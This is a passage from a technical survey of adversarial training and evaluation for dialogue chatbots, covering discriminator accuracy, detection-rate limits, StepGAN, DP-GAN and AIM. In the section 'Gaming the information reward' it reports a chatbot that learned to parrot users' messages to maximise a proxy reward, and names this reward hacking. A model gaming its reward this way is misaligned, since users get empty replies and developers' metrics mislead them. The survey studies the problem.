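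The two rankings of equal-length replies had an average Spearman correlation of −0.02, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. The discriminator may have picked up something about the replies that the generator's probabilities don't capture, but a discriminator that ordered equal-length replies at random would also produce a correlation near zero. The 62.5% accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because length could account for much of it, and Kannan and Vinyals don't report accuracy on replies matched for length. The missing "Thank you" suggests the discriminator had picked up at least some real signal.

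Kannan and Vinyals acknowledged having no evidence that models that fooled the discriminator more often did better with human raters. They noted that they had tested random samples, whereas deployed systems usually search for the most likely reply. Smart Reply also chose its suggestions from a vetted list and penalized replies that suit almost any email. The 62.5% figure therefore describes the underlying model, not the suggestions users saw.

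### Giving the evaluator an exam

Li and colleagues defined adversarial success as one minus the evaluator's accuracy. A chatbot that the evaluator always catches scores 0, and one that reduces it to guessing scores 0.5. The evaluator shares no parameters with the discriminator used in training. An evaluator that always guesses would give every chatbot a perfect 0.5, so Li and colleagues first tested theirs on four tasks with known answers.

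| Examples labelled "human" | Examples labelled "machine" | Correct adversarial success |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Other human dialogues | 0.5 |
| Machine dialogues | Other machine dialogues | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | Random human lines | 0 |
| Human dialogues | The same dialogues, with each reply replaced by the line that came after it | 0 |

The evaluator reliability error is the average distance between the evaluator's results and the correct ones. Li and colleagues report errors from 0.152 to 0.232 for four designs. Random guessing would have an error of 0.25, so these errors are less impressive than they look. Guessing gives 0.5 on every task, which is exactly right on the first two and off by 0.5 on the other two.

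The first two tasks are very easy, since no classifier can do much better or worse than chance when the labels are meaningless. If the evaluators got both exactly right, all of the error came from the other two tasks, and their average accuracy on those was one minus twice the error.

| Evaluator | Reliability error | Implied accuracy on the last two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.250 | 50% |
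| Linear classifier on words | 0.232 | 54% |
| Neural network, turns joined end to end | 0.209 | 58% |
| Hierarchical neural network | 0.193 | 61% |
| Linear classifier on words, neural features and reply probabilities | 0.152 | 70% |

Li and colleagues used the hierarchical network for their main results because it could be trained end to end, although it wasn't the most reliable. Its structure is similar to that of the discriminator that supplied the reward in training. It was poor at telling a real reply from an irrelevant one, with an accuracy of about 61%, yet it recognized most chatbots' replies as machine-written more than 90% of the time. It presumably relied mainly on their style and stock phrases, without needing to judge whether they answered the message.

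### Random sampling beats every trained model

The hierarchical evaluator produced the scores below. The second check, machine-versus-random accuracy, measures how often a classifier correctly tells the chatbot's replies from randomly picked human lines. Li and colleagues treat higher values as better on both measures.

| System | Adversarial success | Machine-versus-random accuracy |
|---|---|---|
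| Maximum likelihood, beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Maximum likelihood, greedy (always the likeliest next word) | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Re-ranking by how well the reply predicts the message | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Re-ranking with a penalty for common replies | 0.090 | 0.880 |
| Adversarial training, plain REINFORCE | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, word-level rewards | 0.098 | 0.952 |
| Maximum likelihood, random sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |

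Random sampling without adversarial training does almost four times as well as the best adversarially trained system, but its replies are often nonsense. It answers a remark about testing Sammy's response to conditioning with "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects", and "I was kinda hoping that you were my dad" with "shiny gold gold and silver in the mountains."

Part of the explanation is that being predictable lowers a chatbot's adversarial success. In the example with three replies to "How was your day?", the best discriminator labels "Fine" as machine and the other two as human. If the model samples its replies, the discriminator correctly labels 80% of machine replies and 50% of human ones, so its accuracy is 65% and adversarial success is 0.35. If the model always gives its most likely reply, "Fine", accuracy rises to 75% and adversarial success falls to 0.25.

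The effect is much stronger when there are more possible replies. Suppose a chatbot always answers a message with the same excellent reply, which one person in a hundred would give. The best possible discriminator then identifies every machine reply and mislabels only 1% of the human ones, for an accuracy of 99.5%. A high detection rate proves that the chatbot's replies are distributed differently from people's, but they may still be good replies.

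Sampled replies don't have this giveaway. The evaluator can catch them only by detecting that they don't make sense, and the control tasks suggest it was bad at this.

Li and colleagues added the machine-versus-random check to catch such cases. They take the low score of 0.679 to mean that sampled replies resemble random human lines. Judging by the published samples, they are right about the replies, but the score alone doesn't prove it. A perfect chatbot would write human replies, so telling them from random lines would be the same as the third control task. If the fourth task was at least as hard as the third and the evaluator did no worse than chance on it, the reliability error implies an accuracy of roughly 61% to 73% on the third. A perfect chatbot would therefore score about the same on this check as random sampling did. Beam search, the dullest method, scores 0.942. The check can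 flag a possible problem, but judging the replies still requires reading them.

The scores are also weak evidence for adversarial training. Adversarial training with word-level rewards beats the first re-ranking method by 0.025, but with plain REINFORCE it scores below the second. Li and colleagues expected some advantage because their training objective resembles the measure. The human judges saw a much larger difference between the adversarial system and re-ranking.

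Sampling still made generated text harder for classifiers to detect two years later, with a far stronger generator. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested passages of web text written by OpenAI's language model GPT-2. When the model chose only from the 40 most likely next words, a trained classifier was right 88% of the time and people were right 64% of the time. When it sampled from its whole vocabulary, the classifier's accuracy fell to 79% and people's rose to 71%. Restricting the choice prevents the odd words that people notice, but it makes the model overuse common words, which a classifier detects easily.

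The classifiers also failed when the sampling method changed. One trained on restricted output was right 90.1% of the time on other restricted output, but only 43.8% of the time on unrestricted output from the same model, which is worse than guessing. This supports retraining a discriminator throughout the chatbot's training, since a policy update can change the replies as much as a new sampling setting does.

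### People and a discriminator on the same task

Bruni and Fernández (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, gave people and a discriminator the same dialogues. They trained the discriminator on about 3.3 million passages from film scripts, subtitles and telephone calls. In the negative examples, a random line replaced the last one, so the training data contained no machine-written replies. People read one or two lines of context and a reply, then decided whether the reply was the real continuation or a random one. Three people judged each of 900 passages.

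Bruni and Fernández then repeated the comparison with replies from a chatbot in place of the random lines.

| Source of dialogues | Real or random: discriminator | Real or random: people | Real or generated: discriminator | Real or generated: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 58.3% | 67.0% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Film scripts | 67.7% | 67.7% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Film subtitles | 73.7% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 51.1% |

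People were right only about two-thirds of the time even with random lines, and they often disagreed with one another. With so little context, many random lines could plausibly come next. A discriminator with 61% accuracy on such material looks less incompetent when compared with people, though their accuracy is a low standard here.

People performed at chance on generated replies, accepting between 66% and 80% of them as real continuations, about the same share as for the actual ones. This isn't quite passing a Turing test, because the question was whether a reply belonged to the conversation, and a bland reply fits almost anywhere. Bruni and Fernández also left repeated replies out of the sample, which removed the clearest sign of a dull chatbot.

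The discriminator stayed above chance, but the samples were small. Each source contributed 30 generated replies and, judging by the reported rates, 30 real ones. On telephone calls, the discriminator got only four more right than expected from guessing. Across all three sources, it got 114 of 180 right, or 63%, which is very unlikely to be luck.

That 63% is far below the 95% rate at which the Stanford evaluator recognized a similar chatbot, also an encoder-decoder model trained on OpenSubtitles with two lines of context. The gap is probably due mostly to how the discriminators were trained. The Stanford one was trained on the chatbot's own replies, while the Amsterdam one was trained only to recognize out-of-place lines. A detection rate therefore depends as much on the discriminator and its training data as on the chatbot.

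More recent studies also find that classifiers outperform people at telling human text from machine text. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 participants pairs of Reddit conversations, one real and one written by a language model. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, trained classifiers on single social media replies by nine open-weight models, most of them small. When the models were given a standard prompt describing the user, the classifiers were at least 85% accurate. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) also reports that individually plausible machine-written posts still differ from human ones in consistent, detectable ways.

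### What a low detection rate can show

A detection rate can show the minimum mismatch between a model's replies and people's, but not the maximum. The best accuracy any discriminator can reach is 1/2 + T/2, where T is the total variation distance, the share of the model's probability that would have to move to other replies to match people exactly. Real discriminators can't exceed this, apart from luck in a small test, so the 62.5% on Smart Reply shows that at least a quarter of that generator's probability would have to move. The true share could be larger, since a better discriminator might have found more. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, make the same point about any evaluator with limited information: it may detect a poor model but "cannot certify that it is good".

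A classifier can easily miss differences that an ideal one would detect. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) compared two artificial distributions that an ideal classifier could tell apart with 65% accuracy. A neural network with too few training examples or too few units scored about 50%, as it would if the distributions were identical. Bischoff and colleagues warn that researchers who want a good score for their generator can get one by putting too little effort into the classifier.

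High accuracy can also exaggerate a difference, because a classifier can combine many tiny clues. If two bell curves are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the best classifier is right 55% of the time. With a hundred independent measurements that each differ this slightly, it is right 89% of the time. Text offers many such clues, so a classifier may easily recognize a chatbot even if no single reply looks odd to a reader.

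Human judges don't solve the problem, because somebody who sees one reply at a time can't tell that the chatbot gives it too often. Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on Reddit small talk. Twenty crowdworkers rated how typical each reply was, and a simple classifier used the average rating to guess whether a person had written it. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7, which makes word choices more predictable, cut the classifier's accuracy from 72% to 54%, so by that measure the chatbot's replies were almost indistinguishable from human ones. When the classifier also used the model's own probability for each reply, its accuracy was still 72% at temperature 1 but about 76% at 0.7. The lower temperature had made the replies more typical but also less varied, which the ratings didn't measure.

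This method works because the ideal discriminator needs only two numbers, p and q. The model gives q exactly, and the ratings are a proxy for p. The method is more trustworthy than a network that has to learn everything from text, but it takes 20 people per reply, which would be far too slow and expensive for a training reward.

Kannan and Vinyals left open whether replies that pass as human are better replies, and none of this settles the question. Pagan and colleagues came close to testing it. They had each model write 20 candidate replies to a message and picked the one that a frozen classifier rated most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered the accuracy of a separate classifier by 5 to 10 percentage points. They also picked the candidate closest in meaning to what the real user had written. Both methods picked the same reply in only 5 to 10% of cases, compared with the 5% expected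 by chance.

Pagan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sounding human and saying what a person would say, but the overlap suggests that the two are nearly unrelated. Picking the most human-sounding candidate barely changed the similarity in meaning. Matching one user's reply is a harsh test, since many other replies could be just as good. Still, a reward for passing as human seems to do little to make a model say the right thing.

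## Finer rewards and different judges in 2018: StepGAN, DP-GAN and AIM

Three systems from 2018 each addressed a different problem with the Stanford reward. The reward was a noisy measure of which words had helped, so StepGAN gives every word its own score. It also fell to nearly zero when the discriminator became too accurate, so DP-GAN replaces the classifier with a language model as the discriminator, whose scores don't level off. Finally, the reward depended little on whether a reply answered the message, so AIM adds a second reward for replies that are specific to the message.

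All three produced more varied replies than maximum likelihood training. However, StepGAN's replies were less coherent, DP-GAN did badly when other researchers tried it on a smaller dataset, and human judges only slightly preferred AIM's replies to those of a simpler re-ranking method.

### Dividing a reply's score among its words

Tuan and Lee (2018), in *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation*, wanted the benefit of SeqGAN's completions without the cost. Those completions estimate a value Q for each word: the average score of all the replies the generator might go on to produce from that point. For a message x and a reply y of M words, Tuan and Lee prove that

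E[D(x, y)] = E[(Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_M) / M],

where both averages run over the generator's own replies. The proof is short. Averaging over the completions of each fragment, and then over the fragments, is the same as averaging over whole replies. Each of the M terms therefore has the same average as D itself.

StepGAN's discriminator reads the message, then the reply, and outputs a number after each word of the reply. The average of these numbers is D, and Tuan and Lee train the discriminator in the usual way to make D high for human replies and low for generated ones. They then use each word's number as its Q in the policy-gradient update, with another network supplying the baseline. This adds almost no computation, whereas sampling five completions per fragment made a training step on dialogue about five times slower.

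StepGAN requires the word scores in each reply to average to that reply's overall score, but this identity holds only on average over many replies (and, strictly, only if they all have the same length). Suppose the generator answers "What's your name?" with "I'm John" half the time and "I'm sorry" the other half, and the two replies score 0.6 and 0.4. The correct score for "I'm" is then 0.5, the average of the two. The correct word scores for "I'm John" are 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.55 instead of 0.6. For "I'm sorry" they are 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.45 instead of 0.4. The errors cancel when averaged over the two replies.

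StepGAN's discriminator, however, has to produce averages of exactly 0.6 and 0.4. If it gives "I'm" a score of 0.5, it must give "John" 0.7 and "sorry" 0.3, which doubles the true difference between them. It could also give "I'm" 0.3, "John" 0.9 and "sorry" 0.5, because the training constrains only the averages. Subtracting the baseline removes the ambiguity in this example, since either way "John" is 0.2 above the average for its position and "sorry" is 0.2 below. But if the generator also used other opening words, the arbitrary score for "I'm" would affect how likely it became to open with that word. So the identity motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that the word scores are right, and experiments have to show whether they are good enough.

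### A task where every right answer is known

Tuan and Lee first used a counting task. A network reads up to ten digits, picks one, and outputs the number of digits before it, the digit itself and the number of digits after it. For the input 1, 8, 3, the right answers are (0, 1, 2), (1, 8, 1) and (2, 3, 0). An input has about five right answers on average, so the task resembles conversation, where several replies can be acceptable. But here the researchers could count both the wrong answers a model gave and the right ones it never gave.

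They trained a generator by maximum likelihood on 100,000 examples until it converged, then continued with adversarial training for 5,000 iterations, using different ways of rewarding a word:

- Whole reply: every word gets the score of the finished reply. Tuan and Lee call this SeqGAN, although the original SeqGAN also used completions.
- Completions: each word gets the average score of several completions, as in the original SeqGAN.
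- Random fragments: the discriminator trains on one random fragment per reply, as in the faster of the Stanford methods.
- MaskGAN: the discriminator trains on every fragment, and each word gets the sum of its own score and those of all later words.
- StepGAN: each word gets its share of the average. A weighted version makes larger updates for early words than for late ones.

In the results, precision is the percentage of a model's answers that are right, and recall is the percentage of the right answers that appear among 100 random samples. Forward KL penalizes missing answers heavily.

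| Training | Precision of top answer | Precision of samples | Recall of samples | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 87.07 | 71.92 | 69.43 | 0.62 |
| Whole reply | 88.01 | 71.97 | 69.85 | 0.60 |
| Random fragments | 88.26 | 72.37 | 68.43 | 0.67 |
| Completions | 88.55 | 72.16 | 68.87 | 0.66 |
| MaskGAN | 90.75 | 75.54 | 61.32 | 1.09 |
| StepGAN | 90.94 | 72.70 | 69.47 | 0.64 |
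| StepGAN, weighted | 93.04 | 73.83 | 69.67 | 0.69 |

Every adversarial method made the top answer more reliable, and the weighted StepGAN nearly halved the error rate. This is cleaner evidence than Stanford's human evaluation, because the likelihood model had already converged and more training of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. When Tuan and Lee repeated the experiment with different random starting weights, the weighted StepGAN again did best, and its results varied least.

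MaskGAN's samples were right more often than any other method's, but they covered 8 percentage points fewer of the right answers than before adversarial training. This drop is a direct measure of mode collapse, which is harder to detect in conversation because nobody can list all the acceptable replies. A researcher who checked only whether the replies were good would miss it. The cause is unclear. Summing later scores gives early words larger rewards, and in this task the first number determines the rest of the answer, so large updates there could push the model towards a few answers. But the weighted StepGAN also gives early words more weight, and its recall didn't fall.

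The original *MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) trained a generator for a somewhat different task, filling in blanked-out words, partly in the hope that the surrounding text would limit mode collapse. Its discriminator estimates the probability that each filled-in word is the real one. The discriminator must be given the positions of the blanks, because otherwise it couldn't identify which "director" is the mistake in "the director director guided the series". The reward for a word is the logarithm of that probability plus discounted rewards for the words after it.

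On film reviews, raters preferred MaskGAN's text in 44.3% of comparisons and that of a counterpart trained by maximum likelihood in 18.3%. Fedus and colleagues also found some mode collapse, with 88.2% of MaskGAN's four-word sequences unique, compared with 92.6% of the counterpart's. This loss of variety was much smaller than in the counting task, although the share of unique sequences is a cruder measure than recall.

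The other methods hardly changed recall in either direction. The likelihood model missed about 30% of the right answers in 100 tries, and no adversarial method raised recall by more than half a percentage point. A good discriminator would have given the missing answers high scores, but policy gradient trains the generator only on answers it samples. Lowering the sampling temperature can also raise precision while lowering recall, and Tuan and Lee don't report the likelihood model's results at lower temperatures.

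The StepGAN paper also adds forward KL to reverse KL and reports the lowest total for the weighted StepGAN. I would not rely much on this total.

Reverse KL is infinite for any model that gives impossible answers, and all of these models do so about a quarter of the time. The reported values, between 6.1 and 6.7, must come from replacing zero probabilities with some small number, so they mostly reflect the share of wrong answers.

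### Less generic but less coherent

Tuan and Lee then trained chatbots on OpenSubtitles. They left out completions because they took too much computation, and left out MaskGAN without giving a reason. Five judges marked each reply to 200 messages as coherent or not, and ranked the replies to each message by how much information they contained. Tuan and Lee converted these rankings into a score where higher is better.

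| Training | Judged coherent | Informativeness | Generic replies | Average length in words | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 50.5% | 42.6 | 115,688 | 5.8 | 32 |
| Whole reply | 46.3% | 56.4 | 92,273 | 6.5 | 38 |
| Random fragments | 48.4% | 59.5 | 107,719 | 7.0 | 124 |
| StepGAN, weighted | 45.0% | 60.4 | 51,318 | 7.3 | 24 |

StepGAN more than halved the number of generic replies, partly because of how Tuan and Lee defined "generic". They counted a reply as generic if it was among the top 10% of replies from the maximum likelihood model, a list headed by "I don't know" and "I'm sorry". A chatbot that replaced these with its own stock phrases would score very well. There are signs that StepGAN did some of this. Its replies had more distinct long word sequences than the likelihood model's, but not more distinct short ones. Five of about a dozen published samples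 begin with "you" or "you're", including "you were right" and "you're gonna be all right", which could answer many different messages.

The judges' scores show the same pattern. StepGAN gave fewer than half as many generic replies as the random-fragment method, but its informativeness score was only 0.9 higher. Adversarial training of any kind brought most of the gain over maximum likelihood, and the finer rewards added little.

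How the chatbot searched for its reply mattered even more. The figures in the table come from always choosing the most likely next word. With beam search, the likelihood model's informativeness fell from 42.6 to 8.9 and StepGAN's from 60.4 to 10.0, while their coherence rose to 58.9% and 53.5%, respectively. A developer could therefore trade a large amount of informativeness for coherence, or the reverse, without changing the training.

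StepGAN's loss of coherence, 5.6 percentage points, is probably real, although it is small for a test with 200 messages. The other two adversarial methods also lost coherence, and StepGAN scored below the likelihood model under each of the three search methods that Tuan and Lee tried.

The question may explain part of this. "I'm sorry" is coherent after almost anything, whereas a specific reply can easily fail to fit the message. The discriminator's weaknesses may explain the rest. The Stanford evaluator identified most machine replies but could barely distinguish relevant human replies from irrelevant ones. A discriminator with the same weakness rewards the generator mainly for avoiding its usual patterns, and only slightly for answering the message.

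Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, tested more directly whether adversarial training makes a chatbot use the conversation history. They scrambled, deleted or replaced parts of the history and measured how much worse the chatbot then predicted the human reply. On OpenSubtitles, perplexity rose by 1.94 for a maximum likelihood model and by 1.67 for one trained adversarially in the Stanford way. On DailyDialog, a set of about 13,000 everyday conversations, it rose by 2.71 and 2.76. On both datasets, the difference between the two models was smaller than the variation between runs, so adversarial training apparently didn't make the chatbots rely more on the history.

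Tuan and Lee also tried to check whether StepGAN's word scores made sense, but the scores for the same reply kept changing from one training iteration to the next, so they measured how much each word's score fluctuated. For "What's your name?", the scores for "john" in "i'm john" and "sorry" in "i'm sorry" fluctuated the most, while those for "i'm" were steadier. With the random-fragment method, the scores for the last few words fluctuated most, regardless of the words' meaning. This suggests that StepGAN's discriminator had identified the words that matter, but it doesn't show that their scores were correct at any given point in training.

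The fluctuation also makes rewards a poor measure of progress. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Training for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) warn against comparing average rewards from different epochs, because the discriminator changes between them. A rising reward may mean that the generator has improved or that the discriminator has got worse.

Zhu and colleagues also compared StepGAN with the random-fragment method on DailyDialog. Both methods produced 0.097 distinct two-word sequences per generated word, and StepGAN's replies overlapped slightly less with human replies than the other method's did. By these measures, StepGAN's clear lead in the counting task did not carry over very well to conversation.

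### A judge that rewards surprise

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Promoting GAN*, blamed the classifier for dull text. After ten epochs of training, their classifier recognized generated restaurant reviews with 98.35% accuracy and generated food reviews with 99.63%. Nearly all generated text therefore earned a reward close to zero, whether it was generic, like "Love it!", or specific. Scores also differed little at the high end, where a fairly novel sentence might get 0.997 and a very novel one 0.998.

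DP-GAN's discriminator is a language model, which predicts each word from the words before it. The reward for a word is its surprise,

R(word) = −log D(word | the words so far),

where D is now the probability that the language model gives to the word. A word with a probability of 0.1 earns 2.3, one with 0.01 earns 4.6 and one with 0.001 earns 6.9. The reward never levels off, since each tenfold drop in probability adds another 2.3. Xu and colleagues train the discriminator to make the average reward high on human text and low on generated text. In effect, it learns to predict the generator's habits, and the generator earns more by breaking them.

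DP-GAN uses the discriminator's scores to train the generator by policy gradient. Each word's update is weighted by the average surprise of its sentence multiplied by the summed surprise of that word and the ones after it. The language model scores every word in a single pass, so DP-GAN needs no completions. Like the Stanford system, it also trains on human text between adversarial updates, but it weights this training by the same reward.

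The log-odds reward, log(D/(1 − D)), would also have avoided saturation, without changing the judge. It would have turned the classifier's 0.997 and 0.998 into 5.81 and 6.21, which are easy to tell apart, but it would still have depended on the classifier getting such fine differences right.

The new objective also has an odd property. Take the three replies to "How was your day?" again and treat each as a single word. People say "Fine", "Tiring" and "Don't ask" 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the model says them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. The discriminator's objective is the difference between these frequencies times the surprise, added up:

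−0.30 × surprise("Fine") + 0.15 × surprise("Tiring") + 0.15 × surprise("Don't ask").

The discriminator can raise this total without limit by pushing the probabilities of "Tiring" and "Don't ask" towards zero. A classifier has a best score for each reply, p/(p + q), but this language model has no optimum, so the size of the rewards depends on how long it trains. The intended solution still exists, because if the generator matched people exactly, all three coefficients would be zero and the discriminator could not raise the total.

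A more practical worry is that gibberish could earn a high reward, since almost any language model assigns it low probability. Xu and colleagues argue that training on human text as the positive example prevents this for novel but poor text. This seems doubtful, because raising the reward for human text does little to lower it for strings that neither people nor the generator produce. The protection comes instead from continuing to train the discriminator on the generator's output. Once the generator often produces a garbled phrase, the discriminator learns to predict it and the reward falls. The updates on human text also help keep the generator from drifting into gibberish.

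Xu and colleagues tested DP-GAN on 1.4 million Yelp reviews, 400,000 Amazon food reviews and 1.8 million exchanges from OpenSubtitles. On the review datasets, the generator had to continue a review from its first sentence. They compared DP-GAN with maximum likelihood, policy gradient using BLEU as the reward, and SeqGAN. Three human annotators ranked the systems on 200 samples per dataset. The results on OpenSubtitles were as follows (lower ranks are better):

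| Training | Distinct two-word sequences | Distinct replies | Diversity rank | Relevance rank | Fluency rank | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4,400 | 4,100 | 1.84 | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.87 |
| BLEU reward | 3,900 | 3,300 | 1.85 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| SeqGAN | 4,500 | 4,500 | 1.71 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| DP-GAN | 10,800 | 8,000 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.30 | 1.55 |

DP-GAN more than doubled the number of distinct two-word sequences, while SeqGAN's classifier barely changed it. The annotators noticed the greater variety, but they ranked DP-GAN only slightly ahead of SeqGAN overall and no higher on relevance. Its lead was larger on reviews. On Yelp, its overall rank was 1.51, against 1.89 for maximum likelihood.

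Length accounts for some of the variety in the reviews. DP-GAN's Yelp reviews contained 406,800 words, against 151,200 for maximum likelihood. The reward for a sentence is an average over its words, but the update for each word adds up the rewards of the words after it, so a longer sentence can receive more total reward. Length can't explain the result on subtitles, where DP-GAN used only 20% more words.

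Other teams had less success with DP-GAN. In Zhu and colleagues' test on DailyDialog, it produced 0.008 distinct two-word sequences per word, compared with 0.045 for an ordinary encoder-decoder model. One of its replies begins "Think that the will be, but he said that they had a think". Zhu and colleagues suspect that the 11,118 training conversations were too few for a language-model discriminator. A reward for surprise could also produce text like this if the discriminator didn't catch up with the generator, but one reply isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

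Ke and colleagues used DP-GAN as a baseline for ARAML, their own method, which does not use policy gradient, on 100,000 exchanges from the Chinese microblogging site Weibo. Judges found ARAML's reply more relevant than DP-GAN's in 56.5% of cases and less relevant in 30.5%. Against plain maximum likelihood, the figures were 50.5% and 37.5%, and against the Stanford method they were 73% and 11%. By this indirect comparison, DP-GAN's replies were much more relevant than the Stanford method's but no more relevant than those of a model with no adversarial training. Ke and colleagues ran DP-GAN and the Stanford method themselves, as competitors to their own method. They used the original code and settings, but note that such systems are sensitive to their settings.

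### A second reward for answering the message

A chatbot can be varied without being informative, as Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*. It might alternate between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest". It can also be informative without being varied, for instance by always saying "I like music" and never "I like jazz". Their system, AIM, uses an adversarial objective for variety and a mutual-information objective for informativeness. The generator maximizes

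adversarial objective + 0.1 × information objective.

Mutual information measures how much a reply reduces uncertainty about the message that prompted it. Calculating it exactly is infeasible, so Zhang and colleagues train a backward model q to predict the message from the reply, and use the average of log q(message | reply) as a lower bound. If "I don't know" could equally well answer any of 1,000 messages, the best backward model gives each a probability of 0.001, and the reward is −6.9. If a reply narrows the possibilities to ten equally likely messages, the reward is −2.3. The 2015 re-ranking method of Li, Galley and colleagues uses the same quantity to choose among finished replies, whereas AIM trains the generator to produce replies that score well on it.

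The adversarial part differs from Stanford's in its discriminator and its gradients. The discriminator scores how well a reply matches the message. Separate networks turn the message and the reply into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two. The discriminator learns to widen the gap between the scores of the human reply and the generated one, while the generator learns to narrow it.

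The discriminator acts on the generator through direct gradients. The generator passes on a blend of all the words, weighted by probability, instead of choosing one. If "fine" has a probability of 0.7 and "tired" 0.3, the discriminator receives a 70:30 mixture of their vectors, and calculus can be used to find which way to shift it. A temperature setting controls the blend, which is 70:30 at a temperature of 1, 84:16 at 0.5, and almost pure "fine" at 0.1. A low temperature is closer to a real choice of word, but then small changes in the generator hardly affect the mixture and the gradient disappears. The variety comes from random noise, which the generator adds to its encoding of the message before it starts the reply.

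The information reward still uses policy gradient, because sending gradients through both the backward model and the generator would take too much memory. Zhang and colleagues also mixed in a little maximum likelihood training for stability.

An extended version, dual AIM, also trains the backward model adversarially, because that model can become bland too and guess the same few messages whatever the reply. Zhang and colleagues trained the systems on 2 million exchanges from Reddit and 7 million from Twitter, and compared them with maximum-likelihood training, the adversarial objective alone and the 2015 re-ranking method. Variety here is the number of distinct two-word sequences per generated word.

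| System | Variety, Reddit | Variety, Twitter | BLEU, Reddit | BLEU, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.153 | 0.084 | 1.85 | 0.64 |
| Re-ranking (2015) | 0.127 | 0.105 | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial objective only | 0.199 | 0.102 | 1.83 | 0.62 |
| AIM | 0.205 | 0.092 | 2.04 | 0.85 |
| Dual AIM | 0.220 | 0.137 | 1.93 | 0.81 |
| Human replies | 0.616 | not reported | – | – |

The adversarial objective alone raised variety and slightly lowered the overlap with human replies, a smaller version of the trade-off in StepGAN. Adding the information reward raised the overlap above that of maximum likelihood and kept most or all of the variety. This fits the idea that an ordinary discriminator makes too little use of the message and that a separate reward can make up for it. The best system still had little more than a third of the variety of human replies on Reddit.

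Human judges saw much smaller differences. For each of 600 Reddit messages, seven judges compared the models' replies in pairs. They preferred dual AIM to maximum likelihood by 53.2% to 46.8% for informativeness and by 52.5% to 47.5% for relevance, so the gain in informativeness didn't reduce relevance. They preferred dual AIM to re-ranking by only 51.6% to 48.4% for informativeness, and rated the two equally for relevance. Zhang and colleagues report the 51.6% as highly significant, though if it is a simple share of 4,200 votes, it is only about two standard errors from an even split. Dual AIM took 3.5 times as much computation to train as the maximum likelihood model, which is a lot for such a small gain over re-ranking.

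Some samples show the kind of specific reply the information reward is meant to encourage. Asked "I don't suppose you have my missing socks as well?", the likelihood model answers "I have one" and dual AIM answers "Check your pants." Other replies are specific but don't make sense. Asked why somebody would throw a lighter, AIM answers "Though he didn't use a potato."

### Gaming the information reward

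The information reward can favor replies that repeat the message, because the backward model can then predict the message with certainty, which gives log q its highest possible value of zero. Zhou and colleagues describe a mild case in the re-ranking method. For "What have you done with him in the bar last night?", it ranked "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night" above the more natural "Nothing at all." They suspect that AIM's objective also encourages this kind of repetition.

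A year after AIM, *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which has the same first author, showed this problem in full. They trained a far larger chatbot on 147 million Reddit exchanges and tried to improve it by policy gradient, with the backward model's probability as the reward. The reward rose steadily, even on conversations outside the training data, but the chatbot ended up repeating whatever the user had said, a clear case of reward hacking. They call this a local optimum and suggest that the transformer, unlike the recurrent networks of 2018, was powerful enough to get trapped in it. By the argument above, though, parroting is the best possible policy for this reward, and the larger model may just have been better at finding it.

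They describe no adversarial objective in this experiment. A discriminator would probably have helped, since people seldom repeat a message word for word and a classifier could learn to spot a chatbot that does. Instead, they went back to re-ranking, using the backward model to pick one of 16 sampled replies. This limits parroting, because the backward model can select a parroted reply only if the chatbot happens to produce one.

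*Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) traces a related problem to how AIM's backward model learns. AIM trains this model to recover the message from the generator's replies, so the two networks work together. If the replies are bland, the backward model learns to guess real messages from bland text and rewards the generator for producing more of it. Pan and colleagues made the two networks opponents. Their backward model is trained to recover the message from human replies and to fail on generated ones, while the generator is trained to make it succeed. They reduce the penalty for generated replies that closely resemble the human one. In principle this prevents parroting, since the backward model would soon be trained to give parroted replies a low reward.

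Pan and colleagues tested this on PersonaChat, a set of about 11,000 conversations between crowdworkers playing assigned characters. With a transformer as the generator, the cooperative information reward raised variety from 0.347 to 0.356, and the adversarial one raised it to 0.372. Similarity in meaning to the human reply, on a scale where 1 is identical, rose from 0.828 to 0.835 with the cooperative reward and to 0.859 with the adversarial one. They gained a little more by adding noise to the encoding of the message, as AIM does. The gains are modest, but variety and similarity to the human reply improved together, and making the judge an opponent helped more than the information reward alone.

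## Scoring a whole task dialogue: Liu and Lane's booking agent

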